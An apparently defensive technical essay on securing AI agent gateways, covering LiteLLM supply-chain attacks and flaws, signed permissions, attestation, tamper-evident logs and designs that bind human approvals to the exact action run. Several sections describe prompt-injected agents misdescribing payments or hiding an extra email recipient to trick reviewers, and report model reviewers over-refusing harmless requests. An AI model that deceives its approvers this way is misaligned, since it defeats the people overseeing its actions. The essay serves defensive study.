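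Suppose a company has ten agents that each hold the key to a different system, and attackers have a 5% chance of taking over each agent in a given year. On average, the company loses 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 systems a year. If it moves all ten keys into a gateway that attackers have a 1% chance of taking over, the average falls to 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. But the chance of losing all ten systems in the same year rises from almost nothing (0.05¹⁰) to 1%.

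The figures are invented, but gateways tend to make losses rarer and larger. The calculation also assumes attacks on the ten agents are independent. If all ten run the same software library, one malicious update could reach them all, so leaving the keys with the agents may give less protection than it seems to.

Sonatype, a software security company, made a similar point about LiteLLM. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* quotes its researchers as saying that a package that sits between applications and several AI providers often has access to keys for all of them. An attacker who compromises the package can steal those keys without breaking into any provider.

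A central gateway can also cause a widespread outage even when nobody attacks it. In September 2026, LiteLLM's gateway software ran out of memory at one large customer because a model provider kept failing while the gateway's cache was unreachable. The customer's whole platform went down.

### Five failures in one gateway

LiteLLM had at least five serious security failures in 2026. Three were software flaws that attackers exploited, according to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which catalogues flaws with evidence of real attacks. The other two were malicious releases.

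| Date | What happened | The assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Attackers published versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | The package that users download is the one the maintainers wrote |
| 8 May (CISA listing) | CVE-2026-42208 let attackers read the gateway's database and possibly change it | Only the gateway can reach its stored credentials and settings |
| 8 June (CISA listing) | CVE-2026-42271 let anyone with a valid key run commands on the gateway's machine | Permission to use the gateway does not include permission to control it |
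| 2 September (CISA listing) | CVE-2026-59822 let requests through after key validation had failed | A failed identity check stops the request |
| 21 October | Attackers published version 1.107.0 through the official release process | An official release with two approvals is genuine |

The March attack began with Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws, which LiteLLM ran in its build process. Aqua Security, which develops Trivy, had discovered that credentials had been stolen and started replacing them, but it did not cancel all the old ones at once. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor*, attackers used credentials that still worked to turn Trivy into a tool for stealing secrets. This let them publish LiteLLM packages on PyPI, the public index of Python software.

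The malicious packages collected cloud keys, database passwords and keys for model providers. They also installed a program that could fetch and run more code. A researcher noticed them because a mistake in the malware made his machine run out of control. Trend Micro suggests that the malware could otherwise have run unnoticed for days or weeks.

The packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), or about three hours, according to Trend Micro. LiteLLM told anyone who had installed the software before 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the first release, to check their systems. Users of its official container image (a ready-made package for running the gateway) were safe because the image used specific, unchanging versions of its components.

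The flaw that CISA listed in June was in a preview feature for testing connections to MCP tools. The feature accepted settings that included a command and ran that command on the gateway's machine. Daily Security Review's *LiteLLM CVE-2026-42271 Added to CISA KEV* explains that it checked for a valid key but not for the user's role. If Dana's company had used this version and Tom from the warehouse had a key for asking a model questions, he could have used it to run a program on the gateway and read the bank credential. The gateway would have identified the key as Tom's without checking whether he was allowed to run commands.

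The September case was an identity failure. According to MITRE's *LiteLLM* (2026), the official record of the flaw, an attacker could send a made-up key to the part of the gateway that handles MCP tools. The key failed validation, as it should have, but a fallback for another kind of login then replaced the failed result with an empty identity object, and the request continued. The gateway failed open, although no service was down and nobody had chosen to let unchecked requests through.

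Digital Matters' *The First MCP Flaw in CISA's KEV Catalog* (2026) notes that the documented harm was access to the configured tools and the services behind them, and did not include theft of model-provider keys. At Dana's company, one of those tools would make payments. A rule requiring a named user with a grant for every payment might have stopped a request with an empty identity, if the gateway still applied its policy after the fallback.

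On 9 July, the day after the record for this flaw appeared, CISA had recorded no exploitation of it. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue eight weeks later, so companies had some time to install the fix, though attacks may have started before the listing.

### A release with two approvals

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a master key for an internal agent platform. The team noticed quickly, removed the key from the public code and identified it as one to cancel, but never cancelled it. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the key to enter the platform.

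The platform needed access to GitHub, which stores LiteLLM's code, so that its agents could propose changes. It held a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation, rather than having a limited account of its own. The attacker took that token and used it to steal two more from engineers who could maintain the software.

A release normally needed one engineer to start it and a special account, tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, to approve it. That week, the company had relaxed the rule to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker redirected the release system to a malicious copy of the code, started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the original rule anyway. They believe the attacker used separate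 tokens to avoid attracting attention.

The company removed the release from PyPI after about an hour and 45 minutes, and the container images about an hour later. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) reports that the security firm SafeDep found the malware copied model-provider keys from the gateway's database. The malware also looked for passwords and cloud credentials elsewhere on the machine, so replacing only the gateway's keys would not have been enough.

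A company that uses another organisation's gateway therefore also has to trust that organisation's release process. In October, LiteLLM's trusted computing base included a neglected key to an experimental project that customers may never have heard of.

### Signatures, fixed versions and updates

After March, LiteLLM began signing its container images so users could check the images' origin. The signatures didn't help in October, because LiteLLM's own system "built, signed and published" the malicious version. A signature shows which key signed a release, but not whether the people entitled to approve the release did so.

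In November, LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with keyless signing, which ties a signature to the identity of the system that builds the release. This leaves no stored key to steal. But the October attacker used the official release system, so keyless signing alone would probably have produced a valid signature too.

Pinning the gateway to a version that somebody has checked prevents a malicious update from installing itself, but the pinned version keeps its flaws. In March, LiteLLM suggested version 1.82.6 as a safe choice. That version did not contain the malware, but it did contain the flaws that CISA listed in June and September, which LiteLLM fixed in versions 1.83.7 and 1.84.0. A company that pinned 1.82.6 in March and never updated it would have avoided the October malware but remained open to attacks through both flaws.

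A short delay before each update works better. All three malicious versions disappeared within hours, so a company that waited a day would have avoided them and could still have installed the fixes promptly. The delay helps only if other people find the malware first, and the March version was found partly by luck.

Waiting to upgrade may also become more dangerous. LiteLLM (2026) argues that attackers can use AI agents to work out from a public fix how to exploit a flaw before users have upgraded. In October it announced a private registry that will provide early fixes for the most severe flaws. This helps users with access, but they also have to trust the registry as another source of software.

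### What services can check for themselves

A company can also limit the damage from a compromised gateway, but how much depends largely on what the receiving service checks. If a bank checks only that a request comes from the gateway, an attacker who controls the gateway can make any payment the bank allows the gateway to make.

Suppose the company instead runs a decision service on a separate machine. When that service allows a call, it signs a permission *G* that names the agent, operation, payee, amount and expiry time. The gateway passes *G* to the payment service, which runs a call *c* only if

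ValidSignature(*G*) ∧ *c* = Call(*G*) ∧ now < Expiry(*G*) ∧ Unused(*G*)

An attacker who controls only the gateway cannot change the payee, because the call would no longer match *G* and the attacker cannot sign a replacement. They can still delay or discard calls and read the invoices that pass through.

An attacker who controls the gateway may also be able to obtain a genuine permission for a fraudulent payment. If the decision service relies on the gateway for the requester's identity and the account's verification status, the attacker can supply false information about both. The decision service therefore has to identify Dana and look up the account itself. The payment service must also be separate from the gateway, since an attacker who can change it can remove the check.

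In AgentCap, described by Suresh and Gao, a signed token accompanies each approved call, and the gateway and the signing keys are among the parts the design trusts. Such a token prevents someone between the gateway and the tool from altering a call, but it doesn't protect against a compromised gateway that can use the signing key.

Keeping the keys for deciding and executing apart helps but isn't enough on its own. The broker in He and Yu's design needs a certificate from a separate approval system before it changes a cloud service. However, the cloud service checks the broker's identity and never receives the certificate. If attackers took over the broker, they could skip the certificate and make any change that the broker's identity allows. If they took over the approval system, they could sign a certificate for a harmful change and let an uncompromised broker carry it out. Separate keys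 give their full protection only when the service checks both the broker's identity and the certificate.

The keys must also be hard to steal together. LiteLLM's release process needed two tokens in October, and one intruder got both in the same way.

Short-lived credentials help mostly after the company regains control. Suppose an attacker controls the gateway for two hours. If the gateway's bank credential lasts 15 minutes, any copy the attacker took stops working within 15 minutes of the end of the attack. If the credential were a permanent key, the attacker could keep using it until someone cancelled it, which in LiteLLM's case took more than four months. A short lifetime makes little difference during the two hours, because the attacker can keep requesting new credentials through the gateway.

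| Design | What it prevents | What a fully compromised gateway can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Service verifies a permission signed elsewhere for each call | Changing the call or inventing a permission | Block, delay and read calls; mislead the signer if it relies on the gateway for facts |
| Short-lived credentials | Long use of stolen copies | Get new credentials and use them while the attacker stays in control |
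| Separate keys for deciding and executing | Signing decisions with the executing key | Make any call the executing key allows, unless the service also checks the decision |
| Attested software | Replacing approved software without detection | Act through a flaw in the approved software; disable the check if it runs on the gateway |

A limit set at the bank gives some protection in all of these cases. If the bank allows the company's account to pay at most 20,000 euros a day through the gateway, an attacker who controls the gateway for two hours on one day can take no more than that. This works only if the gateway cannot change the limit.

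### Checking which software is running

Attestation lets one computer prove to another which software it is running. Typically, a protected chip signs measurements of that software, and a separate verifier compares them with a list of approved versions. *ACLE-MCP* applies this to remote tools, whose software may change after a login check.

For a risky call, the system works as follows:

1. A verifier checks the software that will handle the call and signs a result with a short lifetime.
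2. A separate service combines this result with the caller's permission and issues a lease, which covers one caller, one operation, stated limits on its arguments and the software that the verifier checked.
3. A gate in front of the tool checks the lease, confirms that the caller holds the right key, and makes sure that the software check is recent enough.
4. The tool runs only if every check succeeds.

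In a test with 190 simulated attacks, the full design blocked all of them and allowed all 30 legitimate calls. Without the software check, 30 attacks succeeded. When the check was kept but didn't have to be recent, 20 succeeded. When callers didn't have to prove they held a key, 20 succeeded because someone else could use a copied lease.

Some attacks replaced the software after the verifier had checked it but before the call ran. The gate blocked all of these when its time limit allowed results up to 50 milliseconds old. At 500 milliseconds it blocked 60%, and at five seconds it blocked none. The exact figures depend on the delays built into the test, but they show why a check at the start of a connection is weak evidence about the software handling a payment an hour later.

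In a separate test, 95% of normal calls finished within 15.3 milliseconds under the full design, up from 12.2. The main tests simulated both the software check and the caller's proof, so real hardware may be slower.

The guarantee also requires the verifier, the service that issues leases and the gate to be sound. *ACLE-MCP* acknowledges that enforcement fails if an attacker controls the gate or every route to the tool. On the caller's side, the design relies on whatever decides which call the user has authorised. If that were Dana's gateway, an attacker who controlled it could request a lease for the wrong payment, and the bank's software would pass every check and make that payment.

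A company could use attestation on its own gateway, so that the payment service accepts calls only from an approved version. This would have detected LiteLLM 1.107.0 if the company's list of approved versions still contained only earlier ones, but a company that automatically approved every signed release would have approved the malware. Attestation identifies a program without showing whether it is safe, so it would not have revealed the flaws listed in June or September, which were both in genuine LiteLLM software.

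### Refusing decisions that cannot be recorded

A gateway can also fail without being compromised, and a company will want to know afterwards what it allowed. Many systems write their logs in the background to save time. Shaw cites one gateway for language models whose first background queue silently lost records in production. A common policy engine keeps decisions in memory and drops the oldest when the space runs out.

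Oathpost saves each decision to its database before it answers. If it cannot save the decision, it does not return one, and a role set to fail closed refuses the call. When Shaw filled the storage for these records, the system continued for a few seconds until the remaining space ran out, then refused every call. Service returned within about a second of space being freed.

Shaw's fault tests found no returned decision missing from the log. To check that the test could detect a loss, Shaw set the database to confirm each record before it reached the disk, then crashed the database. Across five runs, the crashes erased seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each run. The log's integrity check still passed every time. A company could therefore have the right rule in its gateway and lose the protection because of one database setting.

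Shaw also tested whether applications obeyed the decisions. Most runs included crashes of the database, the decision service or the cache. In 17,810 calls, no call from a role set to fail closed ran without a recorded ALLOW. Another 65 calls, from a role that fails open, had two records. The client had stopped waiting, run the call and recorded it as unchecked, and the decision service later recorded a decision, so a count of checked and unchecked calls would include these twice.

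The main cost is a limit on speed. Saving the record took about 45% of the server's time for each decision when the system was lightly loaded. Each customer organisation has one log, and each new entry locks it for about 13 milliseconds, so the log can accept only about

1 / 0.013 ≈ 77 entries per second

Shaw measured 77 to 82 entries per second when several writers shared a log. The complete service managed a median of 58.5 decisions per second, ranging from 19.4 to 63.9 across five repetitions, while answering 99% of requests within half a second. Waiting for the disk took only about 2.5 of the 13 milliseconds per entry. Most of the rest went on messages between the service and the database, so sending fewer messages would help more than a faster disk.

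All of this ran on one laptop, so a production system could be faster or slower. The limit doesn't matter for Dana's company, which pays 400 invoices a month. It would matter to a company with 1,000 agents each making a call every ten seconds, which would need 100 decisions per second. Four organisations with separate logs together handled about 3.1 times as many decisions as one, so such a company might divide its agents among several logs. It would then have to check every log after an incident.

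Failing closed also lets an attacker stop work, for example by filling the storage. For supplier payments, this is usually better than failing open, which would let an attacker who can cause an outage switch off the gateway's checks.

### Why the key's holder can rewrite the log

Oathpost's log is a hash chain. Each entry's hash depends on both its own contents and the previous entry's hash. If *e*ᵢ is entry number *i* and *h*ᵢ is its hash, then

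*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function and ‖ means that the two inputs are joined together. If someone changes entry 500 in a log of 900 entries, its hash no longer matches, and neither does anything that depends on it.

But calculating these hashes requires no secret. An attacker who can write to the whole log can change entry 500, recalculate the hashes from there to entry 900, and leave a chain that passes every check. Deleting the last 50 entries is even easier, because the remaining 850 already form a valid chain. This is why the integrity check did not detect the crash in Shaw's test.

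To prevent this, a system can sign the latest hash at intervals. An attacker without the signing key cannot produce a matching signature for a rewritten log, but an attacker who controls the gateway may well have that key and so be able to sign the rewritten log. The company should therefore keep the key elsewhere and regularly send the latest hash to someone outside its control. Comparing the log with a hash that the outsider received earlier would then reveal the change.

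A compromised gateway can still alter entries made since the last outside copy. In Shaw's exports, up to several hundred entries at a time were not yet covered by a signature, and the study did not consider dishonest operators. More frequent copies leave fewer entries exposed, but they don't help with entries that were false when the gateway wrote them. A compromised gateway can record a payment of 1,800 euros to Northgate Supplies while sending the money to a thief, and the hash chain will then protect the false entry from alteration.

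### A recorded approval and an actual authorisation

Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, sets out what different kinds of record can support. The model describes each claim by its event, the property in question, the mechanism behind it, the assumptions it needs, its limits and the threats it covers. It is a conceptual proposal, with no experiments. These are some of its distinctions, applied to a payment of 2,400 euros that needs a reviewer:

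| Record | What it supports | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the approval | The stored approval matches the version that was hashed | The approval was genuine |
| Copy of the hash held outside the company | The approval record existed by a certain time | The reviewer approved at that time |
| Signature with the reviewer's key | That key signed the approval | The reviewer was the person using it |
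| Entry for the approval | The system recorded a decision to approve | The reviewer had the authority to approve this payment |
| The log as a whole | These events passed through the logging system | No other events took place |

To show that a recorded approval was an actual authorisation, the company must also establish who used the reviewer's account, whether that person's role covered payments of this size and was still valid, and which version of the policy applied. A signature from the reviewer's own device would be harder for a compromised gateway to forge, but it would not show that the reviewer had the authority to approve the payment.

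For example, Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reports that attackers used stolen tokens both to submit and to approve the packages in LiteLLM's October release. A record showing that one engineer's account started the release and another's approved it would have been accurate, but neither engineer had authorised the release. An auditor who treated the two entries as two people's consent would have wrongly concluded that it was legitimate.

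Brömme also gives a simple measure of whether a log is missing events. If *N* is the number of events that should have been recorded and *M* is the number for which there is a validated record, the coverage is

*C* = *M* / *N*

If the bank reports 400 payments in a month and the gateway's log has matching entries for 398, then *C* is 99.5% and the company has two payments to investigate. *N* must come from somewhere other than the log, because counting the log's own entries would give 398 out of 398 and miss both payments. The entries must also match in payee and amount, or the false record for Northgate Supplies would count as valid.

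A company might give this comparison to an AI agent that audits the log. Brömme warns that such an agent can itself be misconfigured or manipulated through the records it reads, and that its signed report would look official even if it were wrong. Under the model, the auditor must therefore have separate keys and its own route to the evidence, and people must check a sample of its findings against the original records. If the auditor gets both the log and the bank's list through the compromised gateway, an attacker can alter both so that they agree.

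## What the reviewer sees and what the approval covers

A log may accurately show that a reviewer approved a payment, even though the reviewer believed they were approving a different one. Suppose invoice 4417 is for 2,400 euros, so the payment needs approval, and the reviewer reads "Pay Northgate Supplies 2,400 euros for invoice 4417". If the agent writes that sentence, a compromised agent can attach it to a call that pays another verified account. The reviewer sees that the sentence matches the invoice and approves, and the gateway pays the wrong account.

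Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, set two conditions for a meaningful approval:

1. An attacker who controls the agent cannot produce the approval.
2. The approval names exactly the action that runs.

Many common approval arrangements fail to establish who gave the approval, which action it covers, or both. If an agent asks for a "yes" in its own chat, anyone who can write in that chat can answer, possibly including the agent. A one-time code from the reviewer's phone does not identify the payment being approved, so an agent that receives the code can use it to authorise a different call. An approval for a whole session covers whatever the agent does for the rest of that session.

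The second condition must hold for what the reviewer sees on screen as well as for what the database stores. In the Northgate example, the gateway may have tied the approval to the right call, but the reviewer saw only the agent's description of it.

### The European payment rule

European payment law already contains both ideas. When a customer pays online, the bank must usually check at least two independent things, such as a password and a phone, before it accepts an authentication code. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires banks to ensure that a breach of one does not make the other unreliable, that nobody can forge the code, and that the code works only once.

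For remote payments, the regulation also requires "dynamic linking". The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, the code must be specific to both, and any change to either must invalidate it. The bank must also protect the displayed information from alteration. If a customer approves a payment of 2,400 euros to Northgate Supplies and malware then changes the payee, the code becomes invalid.

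The independence requirement corresponds to the first condition. If the agent's computer holds Dana's password and can also read the codes sent to her, an attacker who controls that computer has both, so the second check adds no protection against that attacker.

Dynamic linking is a good model for the second condition, but it covers only payments. An amount and a payee describe a bank transfer almost completely, whereas an email can do harm through its text, an attachment or an extra recipient. Even for payments, the regulation leaves gaps for companies. For a batch of payments, the code need only be specific to the total and the list of payees, so moving 500 euros from one payee to another might leave the code valid. Banks may also skip these checks for dedicated corporate payment systems if the authorities consider the systems equally secure. Dana's company therefore cannot assume that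 its bank links each approval to a payee.

Agents also make it unclear whether the bank should authenticate the customer or the authority the customer gave the agent, as a specialist quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons points out. New EU payment legislation is coming but was not yet law at the start of November 2026, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026).

### Approvals in ten agent runtimes

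A runtime is the software that runs an agent, and most runtimes can pause the agent for approval. Kodathala and colleagues tested nine runtimes with a scripted stand-in for the model, and read the code of a tenth, OpenClaw. They tested two approval mechanisms in some runtimes, which gave twelve rows of results. In eight rows, they could measure whether the approved action was the one that ran. Of those eight, three passed, one partly passed and four failed.

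| Runtime | Result | What happened after approval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Pass | It rejected a resumed run whose arguments had changed |
| AutoGen, code approval | Pass | It ran exactly the approved code |
| MCP Python kit | Pass | The arguments stayed on the server, out of the client's reach |
| Google ADK | Partial | It rejected mismatched confirmations, but anyone able to write to its session store could change the arguments |
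| LangGraph | Fail | It ran whatever arguments were in the saved state |
| Agno | Fail | It ran whatever arguments were in the saved state |
| Pydantic AI | Fail | It ran the arguments in a message history that the caller supplied |
| CrewAI, check before each call | Fail | A later piece of code could change arguments that an earlier one had approved |

A failure here lets someone who can resume the run, add code to it or supply its history substitute a different action. Whether an attacker can do so depends on the installation, and resuming runs only from a trusted service removes much of the risk. An earlier report listed the flaw in Agno as affecting versions up to 3.0.9, but Kodathala and colleagues reproduced it in 3.1.3, the latest version they tested. A company that upgraded because of the earlier report may therefore still be exposed.

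The approval code in these runtimes usually runs in the same process as the agent, so the first condition fails too. Kodathala and colleagues infer this from the design and do not count it as a measurement. They also read the programming interfaces and found that no runtime produces a signed approval that an outsider could verify. In five rows, restoring an earlier saved state allowed the same action to run twice on a single approval.

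A system can pass a check on binding even if the reviewer saw the wrong thing. MCP lets a server send the user a question through a form, and it leaves the server's wording unchanged. In one test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests, and both went through after the user's side accepted. The MCP specification calls for a separate web page for sensitive requests, which avoids this form, but somebody still has to make that page accurate.

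Some designs tie an approval closely to the action that was approved. In the tests, Google's Agent Payments Protocol rejected every attempt to disguise an amount or use a signed approval for another payee, and Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit refused any action that had changed since its approval. But the Google protocol enforces a total budget only if the company's own software keeps track of earlier payments. Otherwise, two payments that are each within the budget can both go through even if their sum exceeds it. The protocol's sample approval card also identifies a payee by a name that the merchant chooses, while the signature covers the merchant's ID, so two merchants could look the same to the reviewer.

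### How ASU builds the approval from the call

Kodathala and colleagues built the ASU (Agent Step-Up) gateway to meet both conditions. Its central idea is trusted rendering, in which trusted code builds what the reviewer sees from the call itself. In their main example, a user asks an agent to email a report to the user's boss. The agent is compromised, so it adds a blind copy to an attacker's address and describes the email accurately except for that copy.

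ASU handles the call as follows:

1. The agent sends the proposed email to the gateway. It may add an explanation in its own words.
2. The gateway normalises the call, which means that it rewrites equivalent calls in one standard form. It puts email addresses in lower case, for example, and writes file paths out in full. It refuses any argument that the tool's definition does not list. The result, the descriptor Δ, includes every recipient but leaves out the agent's explanation.
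3. If the policy requires approval, the gateway stores Δ and gives the agent only a reference number.
4. The user opens a page from the gateway on their phone. It shows a card built from Δ, with both addresses in the title and a note that there are two recipients. The agent's explanation sits in a closed box labelled as untrusted.
5. If the user approves, the phone signs with a passkey, a private key that it uses only after the user has unlocked it.
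6. The gateway checks the signature, marks the approval as used and sends the email described in the stored Δ. If the agent submits different arguments at this point, the gateway refuses.

The signature covers a value *c*, which the gateway computes in two stages:

*h* = SHA-256(Δ)

*c* = SHA-256(*h*, *id*, *n*, *g*)

Here *h* is the descriptor's digest (its hash), *id* is the approval's reference number and *n* is a nonce. If the user ticks "allow similar", *g* is the digest of the resulting grant; otherwise it is empty. Changing one letter of a recipient's address changes *h* and therefore *c*, so the old signature is no longer valid. A grant can let the amount vary up to a cap and some text vary up to a maximum length, but the recipient and the account are always fixed.

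The card must also prevent attackers from misleading the reviewer. ASU marks invisible characters and shortens long blank stretches, because an attacker could use them to push part of a command off the screen. It separates agent-chosen names from the card's own labels, so that an argument called "Verified by" cannot be mistaken for a statement by the gateway. It also ensures that two different calls never produce the same card.

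ASU stores the private key only on the phone, whereas aiAuthZ's gateway also holds each user's secret key. ASU's gateway therefore cannot forge an approval, and an outsider can check the signature with the matching public key.

### Three hypotheses behind the proofs

Kodathala and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a security protocol and can prove that none exists within a given model. The attacker in their model is the agent, which chooses every call and explanation and sees everything the gateway returns. Tamarin proved that an action runs only if the user approved that action, and that each approval works at most once. The first result depends on three assumptions, and Tamarin found an attack when any one of them was removed.

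| Hypothesis | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| The reviewer decides from the trusted part of the card, not from the agent's explanation | The agent describes a payment of 500 to an attacker as 5 to Alice, and the reviewer approves it |
| Only the owner of the device can register a user's first passkey | The agent registers its own passkey for a user who has none, then approves its own calls |
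| The page shows the same call that the phone signs | The page shows one call and obtains a signature for another |

In the first case, the signature still covers the true payment of 500. An auditor would find valid evidence that the user's key approved it, but nothing to show that the user misunderstood it.

ASU enforces the second hypothesis by requiring a one-time registration code, sent to the user through a channel the agent doesn't control. The third hypothesis is harder to enforce, because a phone signs the value it receives without displaying what that value stands for. The user sees only the page, so anyone who controls the page can mislead the user about what they are signing.

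Attackers exploited this kind of gap in the 2025 theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. Bybit approved transfers using software made by Safe{Wallet}. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that the attackers compromised a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and altered the code behind the software's screens. The signers saw a legitimate transaction and signed a different one. Bybit required at least three signers, according to NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, but the extra signers gave little protection because the attackers had altered what the signers saw.

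The page in ASU comes from the gateway, so a compromised gateway can make the third hypothesis false. The first hypothesis is about how the reviewer behaves, which a proof about a protocol cannot establish.

### Tests with simulated and model reviewers

The reviewers in the ASU tests were either language models or short programs with assumed habits, and no people took part. The results compare what different displays let a reviewer notice, but they do not show how often a person would notice it.

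The first set of tests replayed 609 combinations of a user's task and an injected attack from AgentDojo. In each one, the agent claimed to be carrying out the user's request but requested the attacker's action. The simulated reviewer compared everything on the screen with the user's task and never overlooked a difference. The attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the reviewer saw the agent's description and 3% of the time when it saw ASU's card. The attacks that succeeded with the card all used actions that the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page.

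A second simulated reviewer believed the agent's explanation whenever one was on the screen. With this reviewer, 54% of the attacks succeeded whether the display used ASU or the agent's description. Removing the explanation box cut this to 5%. This reviewer violates the first hypothesis by construction, so the result shows what a company loses if its reviewers read the wrong part of the card.

Another test compared the full card with a short one that showed only the amount and payee, the details the European rule requires. In this test the agent described its actions honestly, and the simulated reviewer sometimes overlooked a difference. The reviewer approved 20% of the attacks with the short card and 6% with the full card. The short card did worse because it left out details such as an email's text or an extra recipient.

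Kodathala and colleagues then gave 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests to 15 current language models from nine companies. Each model judged each request four times with each display. This test is closer to real use because some products already use models as reviewers.

| Result | Agent's description | ASU's card |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks refused, all models | 30% | 98% |
| Attacks refused, lowest and highest model | 13% to 52% | 90% to 100% |
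| Harmless requests refused, all models | 0% | 16% |

In one test of the hidden second recipient, all 15 models approved the email when they read the agent's description and refused it when they read the card. One model justified its approval by writing that "the action matches the user's request exactly", which was a reasonable conclusion because the description left out the blind copy. In three of the eight families of attack, including hidden recipients, the agent's description contained no sign of the attack, and the models caught none of these attacks. The 30% therefore reflects what the models were shown more than how well they judged it.

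The card helped least when an attacker replaced a value with a plausible alternative, such as an account number with two digits swapped. The models refused 88% of these cases. Removing the agent's explanation from the card changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model, so these models did not behave like the simulated reviewer that accepted everything it read as true.

The models refused 16% of harmless requests, which would be a serious problem in practice, but most of these refusals came from the test materials. To avoid using real documents, Kodathala and colleagues had filled messages with placeholders such as "<report placeholder>", which appeared on the card but not in the agent's description. The models gave the placeholder as a reason for 88 of the 103 refusals, and without those the rate would have been about 2%. The placeholders cannot explain the high catch rate, because the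 models would still have caught 92% of attacks if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder were counted as a miss.

The difference between 16% and 2% matters because most real requests are harmless. If 100 of 10,000 requests were attacks, a model reviewer with these rates would stop 98 of the attacks. It would also refuse about 1,580 harmless requests at 16% and about 200 at 2%. The harmless requests in the test were deliberately similar to suspicious ones, so ordinary work might produce fewer refusals.

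### Whether a second device helps

ASU puts the card on the user's phone. To find out what the phone contributes, Kodathala and colleagues tested a version that showed the same card on the computer running the agent, with no phone and no signature. This version matched ASU in 137 of 140 combinations of attack and simulated reviewer, and in every AgentDojo comparison. The three exceptions arose because the on-screen version had no "allow similar" option, so the second device itself made no measurable difference.

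This null result was almost inevitable, because the attacker in these tests controlled the agent but never the computer's display. A phone should help when an attacker can alter that display. It also provides the signature that an outsider can verify. At Dana's company, the reviewer probably works on a different computer from the one that runs the accounts agent. If so, the agent already can't reach the approval, and the phone would mainly add the signature.

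*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) uses the on-screen arrangement for agents that operate a web browser. In one example, a user asks the agent to save a bank transfer as a draft, but the page's only button, labelled "Save draft", would send 5,000 to an attacker. An ordinary confirmation repeats the label. The Verifiable Action Card reads the form that the button would submit and shows the real recipient and amount in the browser's own frame, where the page cannot change them. The browser checks both values again as the request leaves.

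Without confirmation, 78% of the attacks in the tests succeeded. With a confirmation based on the page's label, 72% succeeded, and with the card none did. The share of legitimate tasks completed hardly changed, at 80% without confirmation and 78% with the card.

The reviewers here were simulated too, and the rules they followed favoured the card. With an ordinary confirmation, the reviewer refused only if the visible text named an alarming action that the user had not requested. With the card, it refused everything that the browser marked as high risk. The 0% therefore reflects the browser's risk rules and final check, which caught every attack in the test. The test did not measure whether a person would read the warning and act on it.

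### When the harm lies in earlier steps

An approval card can describe the next action accurately and still leave out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A planted note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right. A reviewer can recognise the problem only by connecting the file with the rows it came from and with the user's restriction.

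Their remedy is an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It shows the user's restriction word for word, the exact pending action, and the combined effect, which in this case is that the attachment contains raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind the stated effect. The screen does not label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to decide.

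Unlike the tests described so far, this study used people. Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each volunteer judged six harmless and six unsafe requests, which gave 960 decisions. The second and third screens each added information to the one before. The fourth, the ledger, contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the consequence.

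| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments added | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| User's restriction and full event log added | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence-oriented ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

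Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The first two screens did not show what the user had forbidden, so their reviewers had little chance of recognising some of the unsafe requests. Showing the exact call, as ASU does, corresponds roughly to the second screen, where people still approved 43.3% of the unsafe requests. This suggests that an accurate view of one call is not enough when the harm depends on earlier calls, though the figure doesn't measure ASU, whose card also carries risk notes.

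The evidence that better organisation helps is weaker. After statistical adjustment, people using the ledger approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than people using the log. The 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true difference, runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the ledger may have made no difference. The ledger's effects on comprehension and on harmless requests are similarly uncertain. The evidence that it saved time, about five seconds per decision, is slightly stronger. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

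Even with the ledger, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. The ledger did no better than the log on violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with each screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, and that a diagram or a step-by-step account might work better. With only 30 decisions per screen, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

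Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, far more than a real reviewer would normally see, so the participants were probably more alert to attacks than a real reviewer would be.

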